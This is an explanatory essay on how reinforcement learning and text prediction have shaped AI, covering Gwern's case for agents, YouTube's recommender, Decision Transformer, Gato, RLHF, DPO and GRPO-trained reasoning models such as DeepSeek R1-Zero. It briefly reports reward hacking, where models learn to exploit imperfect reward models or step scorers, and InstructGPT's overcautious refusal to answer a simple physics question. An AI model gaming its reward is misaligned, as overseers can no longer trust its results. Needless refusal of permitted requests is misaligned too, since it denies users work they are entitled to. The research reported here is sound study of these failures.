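Gwern assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and that it operates long enough for the gains from exploring to make up for the losses. Both assumptions matter because the inequality compares the best policies in each set, not the ones that training would find. On ImageNet, for example, plain RL could in principle have reached the same classifier as supervised learning, but it barely improved. Gwern accepts that agents may need much more computing power to train, but expects their advantage to grow as computers and datasets get larger and tasks get harder.

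The proof also doesn't cover training. The set A includes hand-written policies and policies learned by imitation. Gwern concedes that RL "is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", which supporters of LeCun's cake could accept. He thinks it is still the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is hard to classify in this scheme. Gwern was struck by how well it could imitate an agent after training only to predict text, and he counts such imitation as a form of RL on stored data. If RL means that a model learns from scores on its own attempts, however, GPT-3 is evidence that some agent-like behaviour does not require RL. The evidence is limited, because writing what an agent would say is much easier than completing a long task.

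### YouTube's recommender

Gwern gives YouTube as a commercial example, saying it moved from predicting the next video to an RL recommender trained with REINFORCE. He cites a 2019 talk in which the lead researcher, Minmin Chen of Google, called the recommender YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. The New Statesman quotes Chen's explanation that the system could "lead the users towards a different state" instead of recommending familiar content.

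Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, report smaller and more specific gains. Their model picks from millions of videos based on what a user has done so far. Clicks and other activity count as rewards, which the system adds up over the next 4 to 10 hours, and a video that nobody clicks gets no reward. The model is one of many that nominate videos, which a separate model ranks before the user sees any.

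The recommender could not practise as a Go program does, because the team had no realistic simulator of YouTube's users, and showing real users random videos would probably have led to inappropriate recommendations. The model therefore learns off-policy, mostly from logs of what earlier recommenders showed.

Logs contain more examples of the items the old system picked most often. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem this causes with ten imaginary items that have rewards of 1 to 10. The old system picks the worst item 10 times in 55 and the best once in 55. A new policy trained by weighting these examples by reward chooses each item in proportion to its reward times how often the old system picked it. It chooses the best item only 4.5% of the time and each of the two middle items 13.6% of the time. To correct this, the team multiplied each update by π/β, where π is the new policy's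 probability of choosing the item and β is the old system's. With the correction, the new policy settles on the best item.

YouTube shows a page of videos, so a policy that always picks the same one is of little use. The team therefore multiplied the update again, by K(1 − π)^(K − 1), where K is roughly the number of videos to choose and π is the probability the policy gives a video. With K = 16, this factor is about 14 for a video with a 1% probability and about 0.6 for one with a 20% probability. Training therefore raises a good video's probability strongly until the video is likely to make the page, then more weakly, which leaves some probability for other videos.

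The team tested the changes on live users:

| Change | Compared with | Time spent watching | Number of videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding some randomness and training on the results | A recommender that always picked its top choices | +0.07% | Not reported |
| Correcting for the old system's choices | Weighting examples by reward alone | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Adjusting the correction for a page of videos | The standard correction | +0.85% | −0.16% |

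None of these tests compared RL with plain next-video prediction, because every comparison model already weighted its examples by reward. Each improvement also became part of the baseline for the next, so the effects are not additive, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. The results confirm that RL was good enough for one of the world's largest websites, but they don't show how much of Chen's "largest launch improvement" came from replacing prediction.

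The example is also weak evidence about agents. Both the old and new recommenders chose videos without a person approving each one. The main change was the goal the designers trained the system to achieve. Even the training method changed less than it sounds, since Chen and colleagues describe the new one as in effect the usual classification method with some examples weighted more heavily.

Researchers are still refining this approach. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes another recommender that learns only from logs. According to a talk published by AI Engineer, YouTube has been rethinking its recommendations around Gemini, Google's pretrained language model.

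### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that agents are one class of AI product and not a "necessary engine of progress". He reasoned that people value AI for the tasks it performs. Those tasks are diverse, and he thought the best way to build broad abilities was to combine systems that each do a focused job well. AI research is also a collection of tasks, which developers can automate one by one, so AI can speed up its own development without any single system redesigning itself.

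In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander explains the idea with an analogy. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers could build a car, a crane and a gun separately.

Drexler did not object to RL, which he considered powerful but limited in scope, and he argued that it need not produce agents. For example, RL can train a compiler, the software that translates programs into machine instructions, to choose better settings without making it an agent with its own plans. Drexler could therefore accept wide use of RL with few agents, whereas LeCun wanted to build agents using as little RL as possible. Their positions treat whether general AI needs RL and whether it needs agents as separate questions.

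Drexler directly contradicts Gwern on competition. He argues that competitive pressure gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that human guidance can operate outside the fast inner loop of research. Alexander writes that he doesn't understand why the pressure to build agents would not win eventually. The two sides may partly be thinking of different decisions. Amdahl's law is a strong argument for removing people from decisions that software makes thousands of times a day, but a weak one for removing them from a choice that a board of directors makes once a year.

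Alexander also asks whether intelligence can be separated from agency. People decide what to look at, which books to read and which part of a problem to tackle first, and a system that cannot do this might eventually fall behind one that can. This is Gwern's argument about choosing data, and it undermines Drexler's view only if the choices have to serve wide-ranging goals. They may not have to, since a system that chooses which chemical to test next may have no other aims.

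In Alexander's summary of Drexler's scheme, there was no reason to write a single AI that both translates languages and plays Go. That view looked much weaker by 2023, when one language model could translate, write code and draft a legal letter. But these models mostly just answered questions, so they also surprised anyone who had expected general ability to require an agent. Drexler's scheme did allow for broad services with wide knowledge of the world, which describes a 2023 chatbot fairly well.

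### "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) made the most ambitious case for RL. It proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, wrote the paper with three other RL researchers, including Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook.

*Reward is Enough* argues that an agent in a rich environment needs many abilities to earn a lot of reward. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would have to recognise dirty dishes, handle them without breaking them, and perhaps persuade the family to make less mess. An agent that became very good at earning the reward would therefore have acquired perception, movement and social skills. Trial and error could produce such an agent, so the paper concludes that powerful RL agents could be a solution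 to artificial general intelligence.

Sutton had earlier proposed the "reward hypothesis", which is easily confused with this one. It holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions under which this is true. Even if every goal could be written as a reward, an agent might not be able to learn to achieve the goal by pursuing that reward.

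Some critics objected to using a single number as the reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues that intelligence involves weighing conflicting objectives, which a single reward may not handle adequately. For example, the developers of a delivery robot that has to be both fast and safe must decide in advance how much risk to accept to save a second, and may have to retrain the robot if they change their minds. This drawback affects how well people can control the robot more than whether it can become intelligent.

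Others complained that the hypothesis was too vague. A reply in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls it almost meaningless and objects that its supporters repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. Observers can describe almost any successful behaviour after the fact as maximising some reward. The claim about trial and error is easier to test, since developers can run RL and see which abilities appear.

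Downes summarises another objection, that RL only selects among actions and so cannot explain where new ones come from. Downes is not persuaded, because neural networks have eventually managed tasks that earlier arguments of this kind ruled out. A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so it could in principle produce any answer by chance, including a new one, but this might take longer than the age of the universe.

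The best reply to the hypothesis as a whole is also that an objective can be sufficient without being a practical way to learn. For example, a reward for opening a safe with a six-digit code is enough to define success. Trying every code is certain to work but takes about 500,000 attempts on average, while someone who has read the code in the owner's notebook needs only one.

TechTalks' *Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence* accepts evolution as proof that the hypothesis is scientifically valid, but considers its practical requirements very heavy. Evolution produced intelligence from little more than survival and reproduction, though it had billions of years and an entire planet to experiment on. It also worked by changing genes across generations, so it is weak evidence of what one agent can learn within an affordable training run.

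Downes (2021), in *Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence*, describes a practical trade-off among the environment, the reward and the design of the agent. An agent can succeed in a simple environment without developing many abilities, but in a complex one it may never earn a reward by chance. Developers can add rewards for intermediate steps or build knowledge into the agent, but they then supply part of the solution themselves.

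Even if the hypothesis is true, it shows only that RL can produce general intelligence, not that RL is required. Silver and his co-authors listed language among the abilities that reward could produce, but a year earlier GPT-3 could already write fluently after being trained to predict text.

### Barak's division of labour

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, responded to Gwern's essay in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. He agreed that agents would be useful and that developers would build them, and he did not insist on keeping people in the loop. But he disagreed about where the intelligence would come from. He thought that training a model to predict static data was hard to beat as a way of turning computing power into intelligence, and that RL could then turn the model into an agent.

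Barak's example was GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. He compared the pretrained model to a forklift, which does the heavy lifting, and the later training to a light adapter that makes the model useful as a chatbot. He estimated that pretraining had used 99.9% of the computing power. His comparison resembles LeCun's cake analogy, but he applied it to a working product.

The estimate shows how much OpenAI spent on each stage, but a stage can contribute a lot even if little is spent on it. The proportions could also change as pretraining improves. RL works better on a model that already succeeds some of the time, so better prediction could make it worthwhile to spend much more on RL. Even if Barak was right about GPT-3.5, his description might not hold for later models.

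Barak's view is compatible with Gwern's concession that RL is a bad way to learn from scratch. They differ over what happens once a good pretrained model exists. If Barak is right, further RL should mainly make the model better at using what it has already learned, and large gains in intelligence should still come from more prediction. If Gwern is right, a model that chooses its own experiments and learns from the results should begin to solve problems that it could not have solved through more prediction alone.

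## Text prediction takes over, and RL becomes a finishing step, 2017–2023

Between 2017 and 2023, researchers came to rely more on prediction and less on RL. A language model trained only to predict text could do a wide range of tasks, and researchers found that they could train game-playing systems and robots by prediction too. RL kept one important use, adjusting pretrained language models to suit their users, but by 2023 there was a supervised-style method for that as well.

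### GPT-3 learns from its prompt

Before GPT-3, developers usually gave a language model a new task by fine-tuning it on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, instead put a few examples in the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. For example, a prompt could contain several ungrammatical sentences, each followed by a corrected version, and end with a new ungrammatical sentence. The most likely continuation is another correction, so a model good enough at predicting text will correct the sentence.

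This is called in-context learning. The prompts typically held 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could process at once. Larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones, and GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights), ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last score was a record for models that could not look anything up, including those fine-tuned for the quiz. On some other tests, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, GPT-3 did little better than chance.

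It is unclear how much GPT-3 learned from the examples in its prompts. Brown and colleagues note that the examples may just help the model recognise a task from pretraining. A few dozen sentence pairs are too few to teach French, so its ability to translate must have come from pretraining, but it may have learned to unscramble words from the prompt. Either way, one network did many tasks without a reward or further training.

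In the same paper, Brown and colleagues wrote that pure prediction would probably reach its limits, because the training loss gives every token equal weight, whether or not it matters, and a useful assistant may need to pursue goals as well as predict. They suggested adding images, learning the objective from people, and fine-tuning with RL, the last two of which together are roughly RLHF.

### Decision Transformer: asking for a high score

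In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied next-token prediction to control. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-3, on recorded attempts at a task, without letting it make new ones. Plain imitation copies the bad attempts along with the good ones. Q-learning can do better, but it may overrate an action that rarely appears in the recordings, and the agent can't test the action to correct the error.

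Decision Transformer labels every step of a recording with its return-to-go, the total reward the agent went on to earn:

$$\hat{R}_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

The network reads a sequence R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, where R̂ is the return (the total reward still to come), s is a situation and a is an action. It learns to predict each action from everything before it. This is supervised learning, with the recorded action as the correct answer. To use the trained network, an operator enters a high return as the target and subtracts each reward as the agent earns it. The network then predicts the action that usually came before a similar return.

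Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, G, and the training data contain two walks, A → B → D → E → G and C → B → G. At B, the first walk has a return-to-go of −3 and continues to D, while the second has a return-to-go of −1 and continues to G. Plain imitation would choose each move half the time. With a target of −1, Decision Transformer goes straight to G. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with a network trained on random walks, and it found the shortest paths when they set the target to the best return available at each point.

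The example also shows that Decision Transformer can struggle with stitching, which means combining good parts of different attempts. If the agent starts at A, the best return on record is −4. After one step the target is −3, which at B leads to the long route. A target of −2 might produce the short one, but no recorded walk from A did that well, so the network would have to extrapolate. Q-learning stitches naturally because it uses the best estimate at B, whichever walk the estimate came from. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls stitching the central limitation of Decision Transformer and describes later variants that try to fix it.

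Chen and colleagues compared Decision Transformer mainly with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a strong version of Q-learning for stored data. They tested both on four Atari games, using 1% of the experience that an RL agent had collected. Decision Transformer was competitive on three games, but on Qbert it scored only 15 to CQL's 104, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. On simulated walking robots, it averaged 74.7% of an expert's score, compared with 63.9% for CQL and 46.4% for plain imitation.

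Decision Transformer's clearest win was on a puzzle where the agent must pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the third, and is rewarded only at the door. After training on 10,000 random attempts, it succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 13.3% for CQL. Q-learning methods such as CQL have to pass the value of the reward back one step at a time, whereas the return-to-go links the reward directly to the moment the agent picked up the key.

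Simply imitating the best attempts explains much of this success. On eight datasets of simulated robot movement, imitating only the best 10% of the data averaged 56.7, against 56.1 for Decision Transformer. Imitating only the successful attempts also solved the key puzzle 95.1% of the time. But in Breakout, where data were scarce, imitating the best 10% scored 28.5, while Decision Transformer scored 267.5. The return labels therefore helped most when there were too few good attempts to learn from those alone.

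### When a good result was luck

Decision Transformer can fail badly when results depend on chance. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a gambling task. One action always pays 1 point. A second pays 1 point half the time but loses 2.5 points on average. A third also loses points on average, but never pays exactly 1. The recordings contain each action equally often.

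If the operator sets a target of 1, a third of the recordings that match it are lucky gambles. The network therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average score is (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5), or about −0.17. More data would not help, because the recordings with a score of 1 never include failed gambles. Q-learning avoids this mistake by averaging an action's good and bad results.

Paster and colleagues proposed a fix called ESPER. It sorts the recordings into groups so that an attempt's group carries no information about luck, then labels each attempt with its group's average return. They tested the methods on the gambling task, on Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and on 2048, a puzzle game with random tiles. The best possible average score was 1 on each task.

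| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ESPER also learns its actions by prediction, so the label caused the problem, not supervised learning itself. Most standard tests of learning from stored data involve little randomness, which had hidden the problem.

Decision Transformer replaced RL's way of learning from experience but still relied on RL to collect that experience. On Atari, for example, it learned from games that an RL agent had already played.

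### Gato: one network for 604 tasks

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) used imitation to train a single network, DeepMind's Gato, on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures, chatting and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. They converted words, pieces of images, button presses and joint movements into tokens, and trained the network to predict the text and the actions. A recorded demonstration in the prompt indicated which task to do. They kept the network to 1.2 billion parameters so that it could run fast enough to control the robot.

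Gato scored over 50% on more than 450 tasks, where 0% is random play and 100% is the score of the specialist agent for that task. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. Some earlier RL agents had already learned many Atari games with one network, but Gato was good evidence that a single network could also learn very different kinds of skills.

Gato was not evidence that general agents can do without RL, because most of its training data consisted of recordings of specialists trained with RL on simulated control tasks. Reed and colleagues kept only the episodes that reached at least 80% of the expert's score, so Gato copied good behaviour that the specialists had already learned through RL. The specialists also played Atari better than Gato.

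Gato was also limited in its ability to learn new tasks. GPT-3 could pick up a task from its prompt, but Gato's context was too short to hold enough of a demonstration, so the team had to fine-tune it. They tested fine-tuning on a smaller version of the network, using four tasks held back from pretraining. Pretraining on all the other data gave the best results on two simulated control tasks. On a navigation task, it was no better than pretraining on other navigation tasks alone. On the Atari game Boxing, it did not help, and a network with no pretraining seemed to do better.

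Gato did better on a new task that resembled an old one. It had learned to stack red blocks on blue ones, and after fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained only on the new demonstrations succeeded 0.5% of the time.

Later work has combined RL with training on successful examples. *SEAgent* (2025), which describes an agent that uses computer software, first used RL to train a specialist for each program, then trained one general model on the specialists' successes, and finally gave that model more RL. The resulting model did better than both the specialists and a general model trained with RL from the beginning.

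### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Unlike the game players, GPT-3 had learned to continue web pages, and the likely continuation of a page is not always what a user needs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of people believe, which a model should know about but not repeat in half its answers. It is hard to write a program that scores helpfulness, but people can usually tell which of two replies they prefer.

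Researchers introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017 to train simulated robots and Atari agents, and soon used it to improve text summaries. OpenAI later used it to turn GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good replies to roughly 13,000 prompts, many of them from the company's customers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate the replies.

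The contractors then compared replies. For each of 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine replies from the model. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a score, r. The scores are meant to predict people's choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If two replies have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one reply scores two points higher, its chance is 88%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the contractor's choice, so training it is ordinary supervised learning.

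RL came last. The fine-tuned model wrote replies to 31,000 more prompts, for which there were no human labels, and the reward model scored them. The team updated the language model with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. The basic objective was

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

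Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the fine-tuned model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from π_ref. If the starting model gives a reply a 1% probability and the model in training gives it 10%, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 2.3, so with β = 0.1 the reply loses 0.23 points of reward.

The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on the kind of text it was trained on. Without the penalty, RL could find strange replies that the reward model overrates, a form of reward hacking. The penalty also helps preserve variety in the model's replies. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of an online course that the first team to apply RLHF to language models automatically adjusted the penalty's weight, β, to keep the drift near a target. Many recent recipes omit the penalty, partly because a program that checks answers is harder to exploit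 than a reward model.

RLHF used RL without making the model much of an agent. Each episode was a single reply, so the model never had to respond to what happened after it answered.

### A small tuned model beats a large untuned one

The contractors preferred replies from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 had well-chosen examples in its prompt. Contractors who had not produced any of the training data had similar preferences.

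This comparison measured how well the models responded to customers' requests, not how much they knew. It also tested the whole process, including the supervised stage. GPT-3 did worst, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did better, the supervised model did better still, and the RLHF models did best, so RL produced only part of the improvement.

RLHF also lowered the model's scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the RL stage. The model could also be too cautious. When asked what would happen if someone fired a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the contractors had favoured humble answers and that the reward model had learned this preference.

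InstructGPT's training showed signs of transfer. The model could follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about programs, even though more than 96% of the training data was in English and very little of it was about code. GPT-3 could also do these things with a good enough prompt, so it was mainly the habit of following instructions that transferred. The evidence was a set of examples rather than a measured success rate.

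All this took little computing power. Training the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Pretraining therefore made up about 98% of the total, a little less than Barak's estimate of 99.9% for GPT-3.5.

### Direct Preference Optimization

RLHF requires several networks and a lot of sampling, and it can be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a model can pursue the same objective without a separate reward model or an RL stage. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), starts from the known solution to the RLHF objective:

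$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy takes the starting model's probabilities, increases those of high-reward replies, and divides by Z(x) so that they add up to 1. For example, suppose there are only two possible replies, equally likely at first, and one has a reward one point higher. The probability of the higher-reward reply rises from 50% to 73% if β = 1, or to 88% if β = 0.5.

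Nobody can use this formula directly, because computing Z(x) means adding up over every possible reply. But it can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The probability that a person prefers one reply depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both replies answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself. Here g_w is the logarithm of π/π_ref for the preferred reply, and g_l is the same quantity for the other one:

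$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big)$$

This is the loss for a yes-or-no classification problem. Each update makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other, and the updates are largest for pairs the model ranks in the wrong order. The dataset is fixed, so the model does not generate replies during training.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People who compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's chose DPO's 58% of the time. The evidence on dialogue was weaker because the team could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat Pythia-2.8B, a small language model with no preference training, and used the best of 128 sampled replies as a rough substitute.

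DPO solves an RL problem with a supervised-style technique, so whether it counts as RL depends on the definition. Its inventors call it "RL-free", while *OffSeeker* (2026), which uses it as a cheaper way to train research agents, calls it an offline RL method.

### What is lost without fresh attempts

DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution, but they can produce different models when the data are limited. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three possible replies. The data show only that the first is better than the second, and the starting model never gives the third. DPO can minimise its loss with a policy that gives the first reply 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time, because the loss depends only on the two replies in the data. The RLHF objective would impose an infinite penalty on the third reply.

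A model trained on fixed comparisons gets no feedback on the mistakes it starts to make as it changes. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used a close relative of DPO to train models in two ways with the same loss. The offline version learned from stored replies, while the online version learned from its own new replies, ranked by a preference model trained on the same human comparisons. The online version reached a higher peak performance on all four datasets, and it generally did better for the same amount of drift from the starting model.

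The offline models were better at picking the preferred reply from a pair, but they wrote worse replies. Larger models did not close the gap. Offline training improved when the stored replies resembled what the starting model would write. Since both versions used the same loss, the online version's advantage did not come from policy gradients. This suggests that a developer who replaces RLHF with DPO loses the benefit of training on the model's new replies, even if dropping PPO itself does no harm.

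*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. As the model improves, it writes more replies of the kind it needs to learn about, so each new batch of comparisons is more informative. In the paper's simplified setting, making the error ten times smaller can require 100 times as many comparisons if the replies all come from the original model, but only a fixed number of extra comparisons if the model writes fresh replies as it improves.

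Fresh attempts may not be the whole explanation. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, found that the separate preference model is a key reason repeated rounds of DPO beat a single offline round. Tang's online version also had a preference model, so the preference model could account for some of that gap. Fresh attempts can also be less useful if the scorer is poor. In one experiment in *CroCo* (2026), a study of tuning across languages, offline DPO produced a small improvement and online DPO almost none. The paper attributes this to the online model learning to exploit the reward model's biases.

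### What people expected of RL by 2023

In 2023, it was reasonable to think that RL played only a small part in training language models. Pretraining seemed to supply a model's abilities, and a short final stage seemed to select the ones that users wanted. Rafailov and colleagues described preference training in much this way, and their method, DPO, suggested that even the final stage might not need RL. In 2024, Tang and colleagues were still asking whether online RL was necessary for this kind of training.

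This view was weak because it generalised from one kind of reward. In Tang's experiments, the models' replies improved at first and then got worse as training continued, because the models were learning to satisfy an imperfect copy of people's preferences. A longer RL stage would not have helped much with such a reward. The results gave little evidence of what RL could do with a reward that stayed accurate however long training lasted.

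## Rewards for checkable answers, 2024–2025

In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a language model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Users could already get some models to reason in steps by asking them to, but OpenAI used RL to train o1 to do it well. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an exam for top US high-school maths students, with one attempt per problem. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 12%. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, o1 reached the 89th percentile of human competitors and GPT-4o the 11th.

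RLHF had made InstructGPT's replies more popular while lowering its scores on several standard tests. o1's results were almost the reverse. People strongly preferred o1-preview, the early version, to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) notes that the gains were largest in subjects where answers can be checked.

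OpenAI also reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more RL, whereas the models in Tang's experiments eventually got worse. But the company did not publish its method, so *o1 a technical primer* infers it from hints in the announcement. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed method with its model R1 in January 2025, and a revised account in *Nature* that September.

The scores in this section are now out of date. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that an AI had achieved a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a much harder contest than the AIME. The leading AI systems had scored 35 out of 42 at the Olympiad a year earlier.

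### A program in place of the reward model

*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a set of openly published language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. For a mathematics problem, training works like this:

1. A developer supplies a question and its correct answer, such as the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, which is 5,050.
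2. The model writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a marked place.
3. A program compares that answer with the correct one and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
4. The training algorithm makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely, and the updated model moves on to new questions.

For a coding problem, the checker runs the model's program on a set of test cases. Nobody has to write an example solution, so the model can find its own method.

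The reward depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess is rewarded as much as a sound argument. A random guess at a four-option multiple-choice question is right a quarter of the time. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because they were too hard to check. It also tried using a separate model to score each step of the reasoning, but steps were hard to define and hard to judge as correct or incorrect. The model in training also learned to exploit the scorer.

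### GRPO: comparing a model's answers with each other

PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, usually needs a second network, called a value model, to predict the reward from a partly written answer. The value model is often about as large as the language model. Predicting the reward is also hard, because a language model that corrects its own mistakes may later contradict what it has written so far.

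*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a method without a value model, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and the group's average reward becomes the standard for judging each answer. The advantage of answer i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where r_i is its reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.73, so the update raises the probability of its tokens. Each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.58, so the update lowers the probability of its tokens.

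| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | None to penalise |

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training penalises a good step in a wrong answer along with the mistake. Comparing several answers partly makes up for this. If all eight answers begin with the same sensible step, the increases from the two right answers cancel the decreases from the six wrong ones (2 × 1.73 ≈ 6 × 0.58), and the update mainly affects the places where right and wrong answers differ.

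If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the same happens when every answer is correct. Larger groups reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, all the answers in a group of 16 will be wrong 85% of the time, and all the answers in a group of 64 will be wrong 53% of the time.

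Later methods are designed to waste fewer attempts. *DAPO* (2025) trains only on groups that contain both right and wrong answers. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) gives more weight to the rare correct answers on hard questions.

GRPO already gives hard questions some extra weight by dividing by the standard deviation. With a large group, this multiplies the update for a question with a 1% success rate by about 10, while the method of Tajwar and colleagues would multiply it by about 100. But GRPO gives the same boost to a question with a 99% success rate. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a bias.

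### R1-Zero: no worked examples

DeepSeek first used this approach to train an experimental model, R1-Zero. The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter base model (one with pretraining but no RL) (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

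The model was prompted to write its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to following this format. At each training step, the model answered each of 32 questions 16 times. Over 10,400 steps, it produced about 5.3 million answers, slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, slightly above o1's. When the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, the score reached 86.7%. On MATH, another collection of competition problems, accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the easier levels soon reached 90% or more and stayed there.

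R1-Zero was a poor assistant, however. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek had made an ordinary chat model, V3, from the same base model. R1-Zero beat V3 on the AIME by 77.9% to 39.2%, but lost by 46.6% to 86.1% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format. The base model had scored 58.6% on IFEval, so RL on reasoning questions seems to have made the model worse at following such instructions.

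### Why the answers got longer

R1-Zero's answers became longer throughout training, although it was not rewarded for length. At step 8,200, Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and accuracy jumped. Words associated with checking, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training but was frequent after step 8,000. One unfinished version of the model interrupted a solution with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

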